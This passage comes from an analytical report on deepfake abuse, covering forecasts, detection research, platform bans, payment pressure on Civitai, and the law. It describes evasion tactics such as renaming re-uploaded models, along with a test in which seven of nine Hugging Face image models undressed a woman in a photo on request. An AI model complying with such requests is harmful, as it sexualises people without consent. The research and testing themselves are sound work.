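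Chesney and Citron also expected fakes to help with blackmail and false kidnapping claims. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) lists kidnapping hoaxes among today's voice-clone scams. This supports their prediction about kidnapping, although it's often hard to confirm that the voice in such a call was artificial.

They thought the technology was sure to spread quickly despite any effort to contain it. They argued that dangerous technologies spread slowly when they require something scarce and physical, such as plutonium, whereas deepfakes mainly require knowledge. They were right about the spread but overlooked one scarce input, trained models. Roop, for example, could not work until InsightFace's trained models were available.

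Their best-known prediction was that a well-timed fake was "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later" in an election. The prediction has no deadline, so nobody can prove it wrong. They worried most about a fake released too late for the victim to rebut it. This happened in Slovakia in September 2023, when a fake recording of the politician Michal Šimečka circulated during the media silence before the vote. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result.

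They also warned of a *liar's dividend*, meaning that liars can dismiss genuine evidence as fake once everyone knows about deepfakes. A related danger appeared in Gabon, where the government released a video of President Ali Bongo after his stroke and people suspected it was a deepfake, though nobody proved it. Recorded Future relays the view that the video was one of the reasons for an attempted coup in January 2019.

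### A ranking of future crimes

In February 2019, University College London's Dawes Centre for Future Crime held a two-day workshop to rank the ways criminals might use AI over the next 15 years. The 31 delegates, from universities, companies, the police and government, ranked audio and video impersonation highest. One of their examples was a criminal who poses as someone's child on a video call to get money from elderly parents, which is similar to the Chinese case of the imitated grandson.

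Sexual images were not among the crimes they ranked, and the scoring method helps to explain why they might have ranked low anyway. The delegates rated each crime for how achievable it was (A), how hard it would be to defeat (D), how much harm it would do (H) and how well it would serve the criminal's aims (P). The organisers then calculated

S = min(A + D, H + P),

so the weaker of the two sums set the score. Ratings were centred on zero. If a crime got 2 for both A and D but −1 for both H and P, its score would be −2, the same as if it were difficult to commit.

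Delegates tended to give low harm ratings to crimes that hurt one person at a time. They rated AI-assisted stalking low for this reason, though they accepted that it could be extremely damaging to the victim. A sexual deepfake also targets one person, but the same tool can be used against thousands. The delegates seem to have judged scale by the single act and overlooked how many people might commit the crime.

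By March 2025 the subject was much less speculative. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an account of another British workshop, describes discussions of real cases, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and frauds that cost tens of millions of pounds.

### Hwang's two assessments

Tim Hwang, a former Google policy official, wrote two assessments of deepfakes in 2020, both mainly about disinformation. The first, *Deepfakes – Primer and Forecast*, written for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, has the clearest early account of what hobbyists do. Hwang traced the path from the Reddit forum to FakeApp and then to Faceswap and DeepFaceLab, and concluded that a few skilled people are enough to make a technique available to everyone.

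He also explained why propagandists might not bother. They could slow down a genuine video to make a politician seem drunk, or put a false caption on an old photograph. Such *cheapfakes* cost almost nothing and often worked.

In the second assessment, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hwang predicted that crude deepfakes would become easier to make but that detection could keep them "largely at bay". He expected custom fakes by technically sophisticated groups to be the greater threat, but thought a shortage of data and the time needed for training would hold these groups back.

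The first half of the forecast was right, but the rest looks poor for non-political misuse. Most of the documented harm there was done with easy-to-use tools, and detectors have given victims little protection. Within three years, models that need only one photograph also removed the need for large amounts of data and training time.

Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at a British research centre, was more dismissive, calling deepfakes the "dog that never barked". Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* disputed this view. Giles's description was reasonable for political deepfakes at the time, but not for deepfakes in general. In February 2020, *Science & Tech Spotlight*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), had already noted that people mainly used deepfakes for non-consensual pornography.

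### Did forecasters worry too much about elections?

John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution predicted in Defense One's *How Deepfakes Could Disrupt the 2020 US Election* (2019) that deepfakes would feature in the coming campaign, but they hardly did. Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model "deepfakes" to democracy*, found perhaps one notable incident, in which a disinformation campaign against Joe Biden's son used an invented person with an AI-generated profile picture.

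The next American election came in 2024, when India, Indonesia, Britain and the European Union also voted. Raza found no documented case that year in which a deepfake video decided a result. Fakes circulated, including one of the late Indonesian dictator Suharto, but journalists and ordinary users exposed most of them without detection software.

Meanwhile, the use of AI for sexual abuse was growing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to Raza. In South Korea, sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools in 2024, and most of the suspects police identified were minors.

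Raza also sorted 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 to see where researchers had focused. Of these papers, 389 addressed a specific kind of threat.

| Main subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Face swaps and talking-head videos, classed as fakes of public figures | 276 |
| Fake voices | 111 |
| Intimate images made by the victim's peers | 1 |
| Fakes spread through private messages | 1 |
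| Live fakes | 0 |

The table probably exaggerates the neglect. Raza's search covered few papers from security conferences, where researchers often discuss abuse, and Raza sorted the papers by keyword without separately checking them by hand. The first category also includes general work on face swaps. A detector trained on videos of actors might help expose a fake of someone's neighbour, although detectors often fail on unfamiliar material. But a few missed papers would not account for a gap of 276 to one.

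Researchers had practical reasons for this choice. They can share celebrity videos fairly freely, but they can't share intimate images of victims, and collecting images of child abuse is generally illegal. Public collections of celebrity videos became the standard tests, and researchers who used something else had to justify it to reviewers. The press also gave a fake of a president far more attention than a fake of a schoolgirl.

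Raza looked for evidence that the forecasters' warnings had prevented the disaster, and found no record of platforms detecting and suppressing a fake that would otherwise have changed an election. A better defence of the forecasters is that a stolen election would affect millions of people, so even a small chance of one deserves attention. That justifies some of the research on political video, but it doesn't justify doing almost no research on the abuse that was already happening.

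Forecasters took fraud more seriously than sexual abuse. In August 2020, Techdirt warned in *Get Ready for Deepfakes to be Used in Financial Scams* that deepfakes might feature in the next big financial crime. In April 2021, Recorded Future reported that criminals were already advertising deepfake services, and judged that malicious use had moved away from pornography towards fraud and disinformation. That judgment turned out to be wrong, as the deepfake pornography site MrDeepFakes alone held almost 43,000 videos by late 2023.

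Recorded Future saw very few hobbyists turning to crime, but thought some might do so later with the skills they had learned. Most of the evidence since then is about software, such as the model that hobbyists popularised and later turned up in Haotian AI. It is much harder to establish whether any hobbyists went to work for scammers, because so many used pseudonyms.

### A forecast for 2026

On 27 December 2025, Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, made predictions for the coming year in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (Lyu, 2025). He expected software to generate entire video-call participants in real time, and scammers to use avatars that respond to the victim instead of fixed videos.

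By early December 2026 the prediction about scammers had largely come true, although it was already partly true when he made it. Haotian AI's faces respond because they follow a live person, and the company had been selling to scammers for two years. The stronger prediction, of an entirely synthetic participant, has less support, because people still did the talking in the best-documented cases of 2026, Haotian's live calls and the Taiwanese romance fraud.

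Lyu also cited an estimate that the number of deepfakes online had risen from about 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025, with annual growth of nearly 900%. These figures are inconsistent, because a sixteenfold rise over two years averages fourfold a year, or 300% annual growth.

Lyu's article concentrated on increasingly lifelike performances. The mass misuse of Grok, which began within days of the article, involved still pictures and had far more documented victims than live avatars did. Like several earlier forecasters, Lyu foresaw the technical progress better than the harm that would affect the most people.

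### Which signals came first?

An observer without special foresight could have watched for six signals: an easier interface, a need for fewer pictures or less audio, the ability to run on consumer hardware, live operation, existing demand for harm, and paid support. The table compares each signal with the first well-dated evidence of harm or of a service for scammers. For image models, that evidence is the communities devoted to abusive images that formed within months of Stable Diffusion's release.

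| Signal | Original face swap | Live swap from one photograph | Singing-voice conversion | Fan-made image models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier interface | After | Before | Before | Probably before |
| Less material needed | After | Before | Before | Probably before |
| Consumer hardware | Before | Before | Before | Before |
| Live operation | After | Before | Before | Not needed |
| Existing demand for harm | Before | Before | Before | Before |
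| Paid support | After | About the same time | None found | Probably after |

Most of the signals for the original face swap came too late to warn anyone, because the abuse began with the first videos. There was more warning for the later tools, though probably less than the table suggests, because harm tends to be discovered late.

Paid support was a poor early warning, since people seldom sell help with an abuse until somebody wants to commit it, but it can still show that a harm is about to spread. In January 2020 a seller on a criminal forum offered private lessons in face replacement for about $20, according to Recorded Future. That June another seller offered finished videos at $20 a minute. Both offers were for recorded fakes, and came more than three years before Haotian's first traced payments for live ones.

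Published research was a better guide to what hobbyists would do next than their current tools were. In 2018 a New York Times reporter used 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to make a semi-realistic face swap, and in June 2020 the seller on the criminal forum still asked for at least 1,000. InsightFace's release of inswapper in November 2022 reduced the number to one. Extending the trend in hobby tools would not have predicted this sudden drop, but the SimSwap project had already demonstrated one-photograph swapping in 2020.

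### Projects that did little harm

These cases are a biased sample because they are famous for the harm that followed. A fair test needs hobby projects that did little harm, such as waifu2x, a free program from 2015 that enlarges anime pictures without blurring them; DeOldify, which the programmer Jason Antic released in 2018 to colour black-and-white photographs; and Ultimate Vocal Remover, a free program that separates a singer's voice from the music.

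All three became easy to use, and people could run them on a home computer or through a free online service. They needed only one picture or song and no training by the user. They had three of the six signals, yet they still have little known misuse of their own. Running on consumer hardware is an especially weak signal, since hobbyists rarely make tools they can't run themselves.

A fourth project resembles the harmful ones more closely because it used real people's faces. MIT Technology Review's *The year deepfakes went mainstream* describes "Baka Mitai", a 2020 meme in which fans used an algorithm from a 2019 research paper to make a single photograph of someone appear to sing. The results were poor but funny. An observer who treated an easy interface and the need for only one photograph as warning signs would have raised the alarm over what was mostly a craze for silly videos.

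Existing demand for harm best separates the two groups. Before face swappers existed, people traded pornography with celebrity lookalikes. Fraudsters were already phoning pensioners and pretending to be their grandchildren, and romance scammers were using photographs of strangers. The new tools made these things easier, whereas there was no comparable trade in maliciously coloured photographs.

But demand is easy to find in hindsight. If DeOldify had become notorious for forged historical evidence, people would now say the demand for forgeries was obvious. To use demand fairly as a signal, an observer would have to record it before the harm occurs, for example by counting requests on forums, advertisements for the same service done by hand, or police reports of the older form of the crime.

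The harmless projects also produce tools that can improve harmful fakes. A fan who trains a singing model needs a clean recording of the voice, which separation software can provide. Face-swapping programs often use a second model to sharpen the new face.

### A signal that is never missing and usually wrong

Suppose that hobbyists release 1,000 AI projects in a year and that ten of them lead to serious misuse. An easy interface comes before the harm in all ten cases, so the signal never misses. But 20% of the 990 harmless projects also have an easy interface, which makes 198. The share of alarms that are correct is then

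10 / (10 + 198) = 4.8%.

The signal preceded every case of harm, but about 19 out of 20 alarms are false. Someone who studied only the ten harmful projects would see none of the false alarms and think the signal was perfect.

Combining signals can reduce false alarms. Suppose that an existing demand for harm is present in all ten harmful cases but in only 5% of the harmless ones. If the two signals are independent, about ten harmless projects will have both, and half the alarms will be correct. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because signals often occur together. For example, demand encourages people to build easier interfaces.

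The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To estimate them, researchers would have to pick a large sample of new projects, record the signals and wait to see what happened. They couldn't estimate the numbers from a handful of notorious tools.

The harm from false alarms depends on how a code host responds to them. Spending an hour on each of the 208 flagged projects would take about five working weeks and could find all ten dangerous ones, whereas deleting every flagged project would destroy 198 harmless ones.

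### Fan-made language models for role-play

Role-play models are a useful test because their record of misuse is still unclear. Fans of interactive fiction fine-tune open language models to stay in character during long conversations. Pygmalion, a well-known early example, appeared in 2023. Free interfaces let people run these models at home, and users can create a new character by writing a short description. The models also respond in real time, so the first four signals are present.

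The fifth signal, existing demand for harm, is also present, in at least two forms. One is demand for sexual text about children. In 2021 OpenAI found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text game that used its models, were generating such text. The game's operator introduced a filter, and many players protested, partly because it also affected innocent stories and partly because staff were reading private ones. In 2025 the security company UpGuard found similar material leaking from badly configured servers that ran open models. UpGuard could see it only because of the configuration mistakes, so nobody knows how common such use is on private computers.

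The other demand comes from romance fraud, which depends on keeping up a false character for weeks. Brundage and colleagues predicted that chatbots would help win victims' trust. That prediction has held up well, but much of the chat software that C4ADS found in scam compounds ran on commercial models.

The signals correctly point to a type of fraud, but they don't show that fans' models contribute to it. Scammers may find commercial models better at languages and easier to use. If companies get better at excluding scammers, scammers will have more reason to run open models themselves, and a fan-made model that stays in character would suit them. For now, the link between fans' models and this fraud is only a reasonable guess, and it may be a false alarm.

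### How soon do amateurs catch up?

Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that other people often reproduced new AI algorithms within days or weeks. Reproducing a large trained model takes longer because somebody has to pay for the training. Stable Diffusion, for example, came out four months after OpenAI's closed DALL-E 2.

Language models have followed a similar pattern. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. The estimate relied on benchmark scores, which can overstate small models' abilities, and it did not cover models for faces or voices.

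The hardware for deepfakes has also become more accessible. Hwang wrote in 2020 that researchers had used up to eight specialised processors, each costing thousands of dollars, to make the most advanced ones. Haotian's customers need one powerful gaming PC. The comparison slightly exaggerates the change, because the researchers were training models, while Haotian's customers mostly run one that somebody else has trained. But most amateurs also benefit by running models that others have trained.

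As a rough rule, amateurs may be able to run something similar at home within about a year of a company demonstrating a new ability. The delay could be much shorter if the company releases the model's weights at once, or longer if the model is too large for home computers. Banks, schools and police can use that year to prepare if they watch what companies can do now instead of waiting for the hobby version.

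It seems more likely than not that, by the end of 2027, investigators will document a scam call in which software supplies the face, the voice and the replies, with no human operator. Scammers already use each part separately, and a fully automatic caller would save them from hiring people like Angel, who asked for $7,000 a month. The main reason for doubt is that scam compounds have plenty of trafficked workers, who may remain cheaper or more persuasive than software.

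A safer forecast is that sexual images made from ordinary photographs will again have far more documented victims in 2027 than fully automatic scam calls. The tools are already easy to use and need only one photograph, and demand for such images predates the software.

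## Which interventions by platforms have worked?

No platform has shown that it reduced the total amount of deepfake abuse. The best evidence of a partial success comes from Civitai, which removed its models of real people, at least 50,000 of them, in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. A reporter later found about 5,000 of the deleted models on another site. The evidence on most other bans is only anecdotal, and in the most careful before-and-after study, activity on other sites rose.

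### Where a company can step in

Ding and colleagues group the eleven categories on their map of AI-generated intimate imagery into five roles. The last column gives an example of a company intervening.

| Role | Technologies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, and the apps and websites that run them | Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 |
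| Distribution | Websites, social media and messaging services that carry the images | Gfycat deleted deepfakes in 2018 |
| Discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | Reddit closed r/deepfakes |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms, and service providers such as web hosts | A provider dropped MrDeepFakes |
| Money | Payment processors | A card processor dropped Civitai |

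A few large companies serve many of the abusive sites. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudifier websites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and Google provided a sign-in button for 53. They also cite a 2026 count of apps that could undress women in photographs, which found 55 in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's. Google and Apple each removed dozens of apps after press coverage, but nobody has reported what the apps' users did next.

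Blocking a program cuts off access to it, closing a forum cuts beginners off from expertise, and refusing payments cuts off income. The table lists the best-known cases.

| Date | Action | Main loss | Measured effect | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Reddit closed r/deepfakes | Expertise | None | To Voat, 8chan and MrDeepFakes |
| May 2022 | Google barred deepfakes from Colab | Access | None | Unknown |
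| May 2024 | GitHub banned tools designed for abuse | Access | None | Unknown |
| May 2025 | MrDeepFakes closed | Expertise | Posts on three other sites rose above forecast | Likely but unproven |
| May 2025 | Civitai removed models of real people | Access | At least 50,000 models deleted | About 5,000 to Hugging Face |
| December 2025 | Haotian AI's Telegram channel disappeared | Income | None | The seller stayed in business |

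### Closing the forums

Reddit's ban removed the place where beginners got help, but FakeApp and the original code stayed on members' computers. Nobody measured how many members moved to other sites and how many gave up. The ban may have slowed recruitment, since people no longer came across deepfakes while browsing an ordinary site. The Reddit forum gained more than 91,000 subscribers in 97 days, or over 900 a day, while MrDeepFakes took almost six years to reach about 611,000 members, or roughly 300 a day. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because subscribing on Reddit took one click and the press was covering the forum heavily at the time.

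MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* quotes the closing notice, in which the site's operators blamed data loss and a "critical service provider" that had permanently withdrawn its service. The provider's identity and reasons are unknown. It may have objected to the videos or withdrawn for an unrelated reason, such as an unpaid bill.

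In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) counted weekly posts elsewhere from November 2024 to September 2025, on 4chan and on two sexual websites that they call A and B to avoid advertising them. A week before the closure, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, a bill against non-consensual intimate imagery. The two events were too close together to separate their effects, so the researchers treat them as one.

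To estimate what would have happened without them, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of other sections of the same site. Write y_t for the number of posts in the deepfake section in week t, and x_jt for the number in another pornographic section, j. They chose weights w_j, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, so that the mixture followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before the events. The estimated effect in each later week is then

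g_t = y_t − Σ_j w_j x_jt.

They also repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the events had affected that section instead. A deepfake section ranks first if its posts departed from the forecast more than any other section's did, after adjusting for how well each forecast fit before the events.

| Section | Average weekly gap in posts | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
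| Website A, fakes and AI | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Website A gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than forecast. On 4chan, the researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts and classified 86.1% as requests for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

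The figures support the conclusion that the two events didn't stop the activity from growing, but not Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's stronger conclusion that the events mainly moved it elsewhere. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed. The researchers suggest that users were anticipating the American law or reacting to a British one. Another possible explanation is that AI tools improved during 2025, which would have increased posts in the AI sections but not in the others. The 4chan result is even less certain, because the site was offline for eleven days in April and a section would rank first out of ten by chance one time in ten.

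The increase was also so large that much of it probably came from people who were not former MrDeepFakes members. By late 2023 that site had accumulated 48,734 posts, an average of about 160 a week. The extra posts on Website A alone were more than four times that weekly average. Some former members may have switched from videos to pictures, which are quicker to make.

The study counted posts rather than views. The closure also took MrDeepFakes' library of videos offline, which may have helped the women in those videos even if people were posting more fakes of other women elsewhere.

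The closure did little to stop people making new fakes. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading nudifier websites drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025. One of them, Clothoff, had 1.98 million, more than twice its monthly average for the six months to May. Customers of these sites need only one photograph, not a forum's guides or facesets.

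### Blocking the software

Google Colab lets people run programs on Google's computers through a web browser, partly for free. Hobbyists without a powerful PC could use it to run a version of the deepfake program DeepFaceLab. In May 2022 Google added deepfakes to Colab's list of forbidden uses, and people who tried to run DeepFaceLab there got a warning that they could lose access. Anyone with a good graphics card could carry on at home, so the block probably affected beginners most. Nobody has published a count of how many people gave up, bought a card or rented a computer elsewhere. Within about a year, roop and similar programs had made the long training that DeepFaceLab required unnecessary.

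GitHub's 2024 rule restricted projects based on their purpose. In *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, the public discussion of the proposal, staff members said the rule would ban tools made specifically for non-consensual intimate imagery or disinformation, and projects that encouraged such uses, but would not affect general-purpose tools such as Stable Diffusion. One user objected that this would make the rule largely ineffective, because people commonly used Stable Diffusion to make deepfakes.

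Iperov, DeepFaceLab's main developer, said in the discussion that his project faced removal in three days. GitHub's support staff had told him to delete its links to MrDeepFakes, and he protested that they led only to the forum. GitHub offered him more time and said it wanted the project to stay public. It was therefore willing to host the program as long as the project's page stopped sending beginners to an abusive site for help. Targeting the links was sensible because many people learned from that forum, but nobody seems to have measured whether fewer beginners went there afterwards.

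Iperov warned that such rules would make developers "go underground" and said he would now offer his next face-swapping method only to "VIP customers". If he meant it, fewer people would get the method, but researchers would have no copy for training detectors, and the customers could include fraudsters. He had an obvious interest in making the rule sound harmful.

In January 2025 WIRED reported that more than a dozen programs used for abusive deepfakes had escaped GitHub's detection. Gorwa and Veale had already found several copies of DeepNude on GitHub in autumn 2023, four years after the company removed others. Both findings show that GitHub's enforcement was incomplete, but we can't tell by how much without a count of the projects it did remove.

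Part of the difficulty is deciding what to remove. Gorwa and Veale point out that a site can judge a model by its intended use, its actual misuse, or its capabilities. Intended use is the easiest to check because moderators can read the developer's description, but the description can be misleading. To find actual misuse, moderators have to follow what people do on other sites. Judging by capability would catch a nudifier described as a photo editor, but also many legitimate photo editors.

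Strict rules can also lead platforms to remove legitimate work. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model, apparently based on so-vits-svc, that made the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing. Many countries' laws would treat this as ordinary satire, but the company cited a clause in the software's licence that prohibited political uses. It later said that the takedown request had come from the rights holder, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there had been official pressure.

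### Cutting off the money

Civitai's earlier rules had done little. From 2023 it banned sexual pictures of real people but still let users download models of those people and make the pictures at home. According to Gorwa and Veale, it checked images from such models only if uploaders had labelled the model as depicting a real person. One user reacted to the stricter rules by spending an hour downloading every celebrity model he had liked. In April 2024 Civitai advertised a private storage feature that would let users keep access to models deleted from the site.

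Losing a supplier didn't stop Civitai either. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* describes how OctoML, whose computers generated images for the site, left in December 2023 after reports that users were making possible child abuse material. A year later, Civitai had about three million registered users.

Payment companies had more influence. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that in spring 2025 Civitai stopped users from earning money with content depicting real people and made that content harder to find. These changes did not satisfy the card processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* told users that card payments would stop on that date, and an update added that the processor had left a day early.

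On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including inoffensive ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and says the site had to finish within the week. It also cites new laws in the United States and Europe, so the payment companies were probably not the only reason for the removal, but they explain the short deadline.

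Pressure on Civitai's income worked where earlier pressure had failed because a company that can't take card payments may have to change its rules for everybody, whereas a hobbyist who loses a model can look for another copy. In July 2025 a competitor, Tensor.Art, also restricted celebrity models and pornography under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

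Payment companies' influence can also suppress harmless work. Civitai's ban covers fan art of Indiana Jones if he looks like Harrison Ford, and Tensor.Art restricted pornography that depicted no real person. Payment companies make these decisions in private negotiations, and the artists affected have no obvious way to appeal.

Civitai's ban on content depicting real people obstructed some abusers, at least at first. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, quotes a prolific maker of non-consensual images who complained on Telegram that the removals "really affect me". Civitai also acted faster than people trying to save the models had expected, and one of them said that many thousands of models could not be backed up. These are anecdotes, but they carry some weight because they come from people who had no wish to make the ban look effective.

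Figures for the whole site are less informative. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), an article by a Civitai user, counted 12% fewer published images in the first four days of July than the average for the same days of the previous four months. That is a short period, and most of the images counted had nothing to do with real people. The clean-up was also incomplete. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* cites MIT Technology Review's finding that old deepfake requests and the responses to them were still available on the site.

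### Following the models to Hugging Face

404 Media found the 5,000 copies on Hugging Face using Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models. About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared there by July 2025. The share that survives could be higher, because other copies may be on other sites or private computers. Popular models are unlikely to have vanished, since Hawkins and colleagues counted millions of downloads before the ban.

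The uploaders gave the copies names such as "Test model", so neither moderators nor visitors could find them by searching for a celebrity's name. This made the ban harder to enforce on the new site, but it also hid the models from casual users, who had been able to browse pictures made with them on Civitai.

A site can recognise such copies, whatever their names, by using a *hash*, a kind of fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Exact copies of a file have the same hash. Wagner and Cetinic's list included the hashes of the deleted models, so Hugging Face could have compared these with the hashes of its own files and blocked exact copies. But the models were still there more than a week after the report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In July 2026 a researcher told WIRED that the site still had dozens of models that named real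 people.

By then, Hugging Face was also hosting tools that needed no special model of the victim. Its Spaces feature lets visitors run a model in the browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that the site ranked highest. The researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman, to avoid harming a real one, and asked each model in plain words to undress her. Seven complied. The researchers also examined nearly 500 Spaces. Of these, 3% showed signs of checking the finished images, and none showed signs of checking the requests.

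To find out what visitors wanted, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces, which looked ordinary but produced no pictures. They received more than 1,000 requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests (about six in ten of all requests) sought to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph. Women were the targets in 95% of those cases, and 6.7% of the sexual requests involved someone who appeared to be a child. Most of the people in the photographs did not seem to be public figures.

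The small sample may not represent Hugging Face as a whole. People who wanted abusive images may have tried one Space after another until something worked, which would inflate their share of the requests. But the researchers had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use, so people sent these requests to tools that looked like ordinary photo editors.

Hugging Face prohibits sexual deepfakes made without consent. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Margaret Hassan cited the company's reported view that it was technically unable to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). A week later, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Hugging Face Space can produce such deepfake images.

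Hugging Face's objection is reasonable for models that people download, since it can't control how they use them. It is much weaker for Spaces, which visitors use through the company's own site. This kind of test judges a tool by its capability, so it would also flag many ordinary photo editors. To deal with that, Hugging Face could suspend a flagged Space, rather than delete it, until its developer adds a filter.

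### A scam supplier loses its channel

When Haotian AI lost its official Telegram channel after WIRED's enquiry, it lost a way of finding customers, and so potential income. But existing customers still had the software on their computers, and Haotian's technicians could still help them in private chats.

Haotian still had a substantial business after its channel was removed. The wallet that Joseph Cox paid into had handled more than $253,000 since 6 January 2026, all of it after the channel disappeared. That is roughly $60,000 a month over about four months. Haotian's known wallets had taken in an average of around $130,000 a month since October 2023. Its income did not necessarily halve, because the company may have been using several wallets in 2026.

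Telegram had also closed channels belonging to Huione Guarantee, the marketplace where Haotian advertised, in May 2025. Much of the trade soon moved to a similar marketplace, Tudou Guarantee. Sellers who earn this much have good reason to move when a marketplace closes, and so do their customers.

### Do bans deter people or harden them?

The main argument for bans is that they may deter casual users. Many people who make sexual fakes are not dedicated hobbyists, and visitors to the Spaces that AI Forensics studied only had to upload a photograph and type a sentence. Some of them would presumably give up if the first two editors they tried blocked their requests. A ban can also keep people from discovering the idea, as Reddit's may have done.

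The opposing argument is that a ban can leave the remaining members in a smaller, more skilled group that resents outsiders and where nobody objects to abuse. Civitai users, who had until then been separate customers of the site, began a joint archiving project when it first announced pressure from its payment processor. They stepped up the work after the ban to preserve what the site had deleted. By July 2025 the group had hundreds of members, some of whom shared software for copying models in batches.

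Research on other banned communities suggests that a ban can shrink a community and also make its remaining members more hostile. In a 2021 study, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two forums, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, whose members moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but posts by former members of r/The_Donald also became more hostile. These findings are only a rough guide to hobbyist communities, because political extremists may behave differently from people who want software.

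Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mention a less encouraging precedent. In 2018, two large American sex advertising sites closed around the time Congress passed a law against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visitors increased on foreign sites beyond the reach of American law, and researchers found no apparent effect on violence against women.

Friction probably works best when the alternatives are clearly worse. In 2018, someone who lost the Reddit forum still had to find thousands of pictures and learn a difficult program, so losing expert help mattered. By 2025, the same person could use a nudifier website, so closing a forum was a much smaller obstacle. For the same reason, a filter on one Space will achieve little while others are unfiltered, but filtering all of them would leave casual users with fewer easy options.

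Hugging Face could test this by requiring filters on a random half of its image-editing Spaces for a month and counting how many people whose requests were refused tried again, moved to an unfiltered Space or left the site. The count would miss anyone who then went to a nudifier website, but it would be better evidence on casual users than there is for any ban so far.

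## What can law reach when no laboratory is responsible?

Law can reach the person who makes or shares a fake, the site that hosts the fake, the seller of the tool and the developer of the underlying model. So far it has mostly punished people who use the tools. By early December 2026, American courts had sent people to prison over sexual deepfakes and over a cloned voice. Laws against tool makers were newer and had little record of enforcement, and the strictest European rules for AI developers applied only to models far larger than any that hobbyists train.

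American state laws also concentrate on users. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws on sexual deepfakes that 44 states had enacted by May 2026. The vast majority targeted individuals who made, requested or shared the images. Only five explicitly addressed the companies or developers whose technology was involved.

### People who make or share fakes

The main American federal law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It bans knowingly publishing an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. This ban took effect immediately, according to *Take It Down Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law also makes it a crime to threaten to publish such an image, but not to make one and keep it private.

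In September 2026 James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, received a 15-year sentence. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that he harassed and threatened several women and posted more than 700 images to a website devoted to child sexual abuse. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and producing obscene material. The Act allows at most two years for publishing a fake of an adult and three for one of a child, so most of the 15 years probably reflects his other crimes.

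Strahler used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), so he would still have had the others if one supplier had blocked him. Police learned of him because a woman reported that she and her mother had received 31 calls and messages in nine days. Someone who posts a fake anonymously and never contacts the victim leaves police much less evidence, and experts told Michigan Public that these cases are becoming harder to prosecute.

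British law also covers making a fake. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one, as the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) explains. The Act would cover both the people who post requests on 4chan and the "wizards" who fulfil them, if police can identify them and British courts have jurisdiction.

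An American law against making such images in private might conflict with the First Amendment. According to Cole, a federal appeals court held in August 2026 that the amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they depict no real child. The ruling did not concern fakes of real people, who have a much stronger claim to the law's protection, but a defendant could try to extend its reasoning to those fakes.

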